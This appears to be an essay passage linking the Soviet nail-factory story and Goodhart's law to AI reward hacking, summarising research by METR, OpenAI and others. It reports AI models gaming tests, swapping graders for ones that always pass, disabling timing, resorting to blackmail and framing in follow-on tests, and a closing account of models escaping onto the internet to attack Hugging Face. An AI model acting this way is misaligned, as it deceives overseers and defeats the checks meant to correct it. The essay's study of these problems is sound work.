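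If the goal varies even more wildly than the errors, selecting for the measure M works very well. At the other extreme, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the goal can become infinitely bad, but only in a case where the size of the errors depends on the goal. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they find that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

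The theorem applies only loosely to the nail plant, because the manager deliberately creates the gap between number and usefulness, using machine time that could have made nails builders need. Whether this produces the weak or the strong form depends on what the plant was doing beforehand. If it was idle, the first 300,000 small nails help and the rest are merely useless. If it was already making the right mix, every step towards a million small nails deprives builders of nails they need, so the strong form occurs even without enormous random errors.

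### Adding more indicators

The obvious remedy is to measure more than one thing. Campbell reports that he and many other commentators expected several imperfect indicators to ease the problem, but that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures. A commenter on *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* who chose such measures for a living argued that if four measures that normally correlate with the goal all improve, the goal has probably improved too.

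The nail plant example partly supports both sides. Suppose the planner sets targets of both 575,000 nails and 6,350 kg, the totals for the mix that builders need. The manager can make 520,000 small nails, 120,000 large ones and no medium ones. These 640,000 nails weigh 7,040 kg, so the plant beats both targets by about 11%. Even so, 60% of the machine time goes into nails that builders need, twice as much as under either target alone.

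Adding a ruble target at the 1:2:4 prices changes nothing, because any mix that keeps the machines busy earns the same amount. The planner would then be using all three usual Soviet measures and still getting no medium nails. Combining number and weight into a single score doesn't help either. If the plant earns one point for each nail and another for every 14 grams, small and large nails score equally per second and medium ones score a quarter less. Changing the points given for number or weight only shifts the advantage to small or large nails.

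Another commenter imagined telling the factory that it would be judged, but not on what. He guessed that managers would expect a simple measure and make one massive nail and many tiny ones. Manheim lists secrecy as a useful remedy, but warns that it gradually stops working as people see who gets rewarded.

A separate target for each size works in the example, since the manager can meet all three only by making what builders need. But the planner has to know those quantities in advance, and anything the targets leave out still suffers. For example, the plant could meet all three with nails made from bad steel. The three targets also take up all the machine time, so a manager who loses a day to a breakdown can't catch up by making more small nails, as was possible under the plan in numbers. This makes false reporting more tempting.

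## How the story is used in debates about AI

The LessWrong post that taw criticised appeared in March 2010 under the pen name blogospheroid. Blogospheroid calls the nail factories the most famous example of Goodhart's law and describes how such cases generally arise. Superiors struggle to define their goal, G, so they give subordinates a simpler target, G-star. A few conscientious subordinates may point out the difference, but most just pursue the target, and they get ahead of anyone who tries to serve both. The post is mainly about organisations and governments. It mentions AI only in one suggested remedy, which is to map human values so completely that a machine could pursue the goal itself without a proxy.

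In *Goodhart's law*, a reference page shared by LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, Ruben Bloom, Vladimir Nesov and others tell the story about a factory that makes tiny shoes, then warn against having a powerful AI optimise a stand-in for what humans care about. AISafety.info tells the nail version in a footnote to *What is Goodhart's law?* and calls it "possibly fictional". The change of product and the doubt about whether the story is true don't weaken the argument, because these writers use the factory to explain how optimising a stand-in can go wrong, not as evidence of how often it does.

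### From the factory to a trained system

When the story is applied to AI, the planner stands for the designer of an AI system, the plan target for the training objective, and the manager for the system in training. Designers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score, called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

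The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as a proxy reward that ranks outputs differently from how the developers would. In the invented nail plant, judging output by the number of nails ranks a batch of only small nails above the mix of sizes that builders need. Producing the useless nails corresponds to reward hacking, in which training shifts a system towards outputs that score better but serve the purpose worse.

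DeepMind (2020) describes a case similar to the nail factory. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. This did raise the bottom face, just as the factory did meet its target for nails.

The argument for expecting such behaviour rests partly on the premise that the training objective is an imperfect proxy for what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) supports this premise with a proof. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that only trivial proxies are unhackable across all possible behaviour.

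The other premise is that training searches hard for high scores. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, explains why a hard search tends to find the proxy's errors even if nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose five options are each worth $10, and estimates of their value are typically off by about $2. Another five would each lose $20, but their estimates are typically off by about $100. If the errors follow a bell curve, the option with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. A search over more options has more chances to find a large error.

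The highest-scoring behaviour can therefore differ from what the designer wanted. How often and how badly this happens depends on the errors in the score and on the search for high-scoring behaviour. Arbital says that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which it happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is more cautious and lists Goodhart's law as one of several sources of reward hacking.

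### How far a proxy can be pushed

OpenAI measured Goodhart's law in language models of the GPT-3 era. Checking whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes people a lot of time, so OpenAI's researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences. In the simplest method of using it, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

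OpenAI measured optimization pressure by how far picking the best of n answers moves the distribution of answers away from the original one. This distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. The best of 4 answers is 0.6 nats away, the best of 64 is 3.2 and the best of 60,000 is 10. Picking the best of 4 was enough to improve human ratings significantly. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarising, it could typically go to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The proxy was therefore useful over a long stretch before it became harmful, which the nail story leaves out. The study also treated human preferences as the true objective, although people can prefer a bad answer.

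Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross. They paired each true reward with proxies of varying closeness to it and gradually increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended up below its peak. In the rest, optimizing the proxy as far as possible did not lower the true reward. This figure can't be applied to real training, because the proxies were blends of the true reward and a random one, and human designers make other kinds of mistakes.

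Their explanation is geometric, and it fits the nail plant well. A program's possible behaviours form a many-sided shape, and maximising a reward leads to one of its corners. A search that follows a slightly wrong reward may at first improve the true reward too, then reach an edge and follow it to the wrong corner. In the nail plant, the mixes of nails that keep the machines busy form a triangle. Each corner represents making only one size of nail, and the mix builders need lies inside the triangle.

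### What the manager knew

The manager in the story knew what nails were for but chose the bonus, whereas early AI systems had no such knowledge. In a well-known example, a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The program was more like a nail-making machine with a badly set dial than like the manager. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

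METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested o3, a language model from OpenAI, on a task that required writing a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it and switched off a function needed to time the run properly. When METR asked whether this followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

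The rate of reward hacking varied widely with the task. METR detected it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function. METR also reworded the prompt for a third task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack and 70% when the prompt described the work as helping Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, the differences between prompts could be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

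METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who cheated in a way similar to o3. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. On these tasks, o3 behaved more like the manager in the story than the humans did.

The ten answers of "no" show that o3 could tell the hack from the intended solution when asked, but not that this distinction played any part when it wrote the code. METR suggests that models may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are allowed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in its coding tasks, visible hacking appeared only once direct tests also showed that the model could represent what the flawed evaluator would accept. Knowledge of the evaluator therefore seems to matter, but a system can have it without any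 idea why someone wanted the program.

Training may also incline a system towards the score even when it understands the purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Across eight settings, the trained model in every pair gamed its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater competence, since some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

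Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports a reward hacking rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, but warns that such rates depend on the tasks and the set-up.

### Where the manager's interests came from

A Soviet manager wanted money and a quiet life before any planner set a target. The planner could change what the bonus rewarded, but not the manager's desire for one. In AI training, by contrast, the score helps shape what the system ends up pursuing. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its results in an evaluation. If it cheats there, it is probably repeating behaviour that was rewarded in training, like a manager who keeps making tiny nails after the ministry has abolished the bonus.

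A system trained in this way may learn something other than a desire for the score. Rogero describes a study in which a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia. It did much worse on scans from elsewhere. In other cases the score itself seems to become the aim. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose work Rogero also summarises, told o3 what users wanted and what the grading program would reward, and tested what it did when the two conflicted. As training went on, it increasingly chose what the grader would reward.

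Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also affect behaviour on others. In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. They also hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training.

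The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring AI. In another, it was a trading assistant that could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules to get a bigger role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, and their combined scores ended between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. Models trained on a repaired version of the coding problems showed no such rise.

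Changing the training prompt to say that reward hacking was acceptable prevented most of the spread. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach models the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 invented documents. These models gave approving answers about reward hacking when asked, but after training they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the untreated models.

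The tests rewarded the same hacks in all of these runs, so the score alone can't explain the different outcomes. By contrast, nothing in the nail story suggests that making tiny nails changed how the manager behaved outside the factory. But the experiment used one model and tasks that were unusually inviting to hack, and Jose and Stastny report that another team found no measurable benefit from the change of wording.

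### Nails that pass inspection

Anyone could see that the giant nail was useless, but bad AI output may look fine to whoever is judging it. AISafety.info gives the example of a language model trained on a supervisor's approval, which learns to produce what the supervisor believes is good, even when the supervisor is wrong. The 2026 survey of large models likewise finds that reward hacking rarely looks like total failure.

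This can be hard to spot in coding tests. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard set of programming problems. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known fix. A customer might be happy with a copied fix, but the score was meant to measure how well the model could solve problems by itself, and copying made it less reliable.

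The same month, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is counted, but METR did not trust either figure.

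Many of these cases are closer to false reporting than to output distortion. On one task, o3 swapped the program that checked its work for one that always returned a perfect score. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a model plays a salesperson who is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can meet it by recording a colleague's sale as its own. The Chelyabinsk tank factory, which reported tanks it had not finished, is a better comparison for these cases than the nail factory.

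The story shows the gap between a proxy and a goal in a few sentences, and it would do so even if the manager were a machine or the factory had never existed. The differences between the factory and an AI system matter when people use the story to decide what to do about AI. It suggests that a glance at the output will reveal the problem, and that a customer able to refuse the nails would solve it. Neither looking at the output nor being able to refuse it helps much if the output looks good or the system has altered the inspection.

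### Whether better objectives are enough

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI, the gap between what people intend and what a trained system pursues can never be closed. No one can fully translate human intentions into a formal objective. Even with a perfect objective, training would not meet it exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search stops before it finds the best answer. They argue that under strong enough optimization the remaining gap will plausibly become harmful, and that nobody can tell beforehand at what point. They conclude that developers risk losing control of such systems unless they set a principled limit on how far they optimize them.

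The argument that some gap will always remain between a proxy and the real goal is convincing. The argument that this gap will cause serious harm is weaker, because the harm depends on the kind of gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results depend on how common very large errors are, and the true reward fell in only a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Better proxies also help. In a study of language models by Gao and others, cited by Karwowski and colleagues, the true objective fell less steeply when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

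Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall, but to use it, a designer must know roughly how far the proxy can be from the true reward. OpenAI could find its turning point, at about 10 nats, because it could check against a version of the true objective. The designers of a general-purpose system can check some tasks this way, but far from all of them, so Maier and colleagues' point about not knowing where to stop still applies.

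Simple instructions reduce cheating in some settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use particular tricks, and cheating in the sales setting dropped almost to zero. In a data-entry task with one missing file, giving models permission to skip the impossible part brought the rate of invented answers below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Both measures were less effective in coding tasks. The instructions also named the exact trick to avoid, which a real user would seldom know in advance.

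Low rates of reward hacking on one test may not last on harder ones. Thaman recorded no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on one difficult programming task, according to METR's 2026 risk report, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

Punishing the cheating that developers catch is risky, because a model may learn to cheat in ways they don't catch. METR recommends repairing the scoring program instead, and Jose and Stastny's results with repaired coding problems support that advice. But developers can repair only the faults they find. Rogero recounts how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026 before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI fixed the faults and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system. Shortly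 afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.
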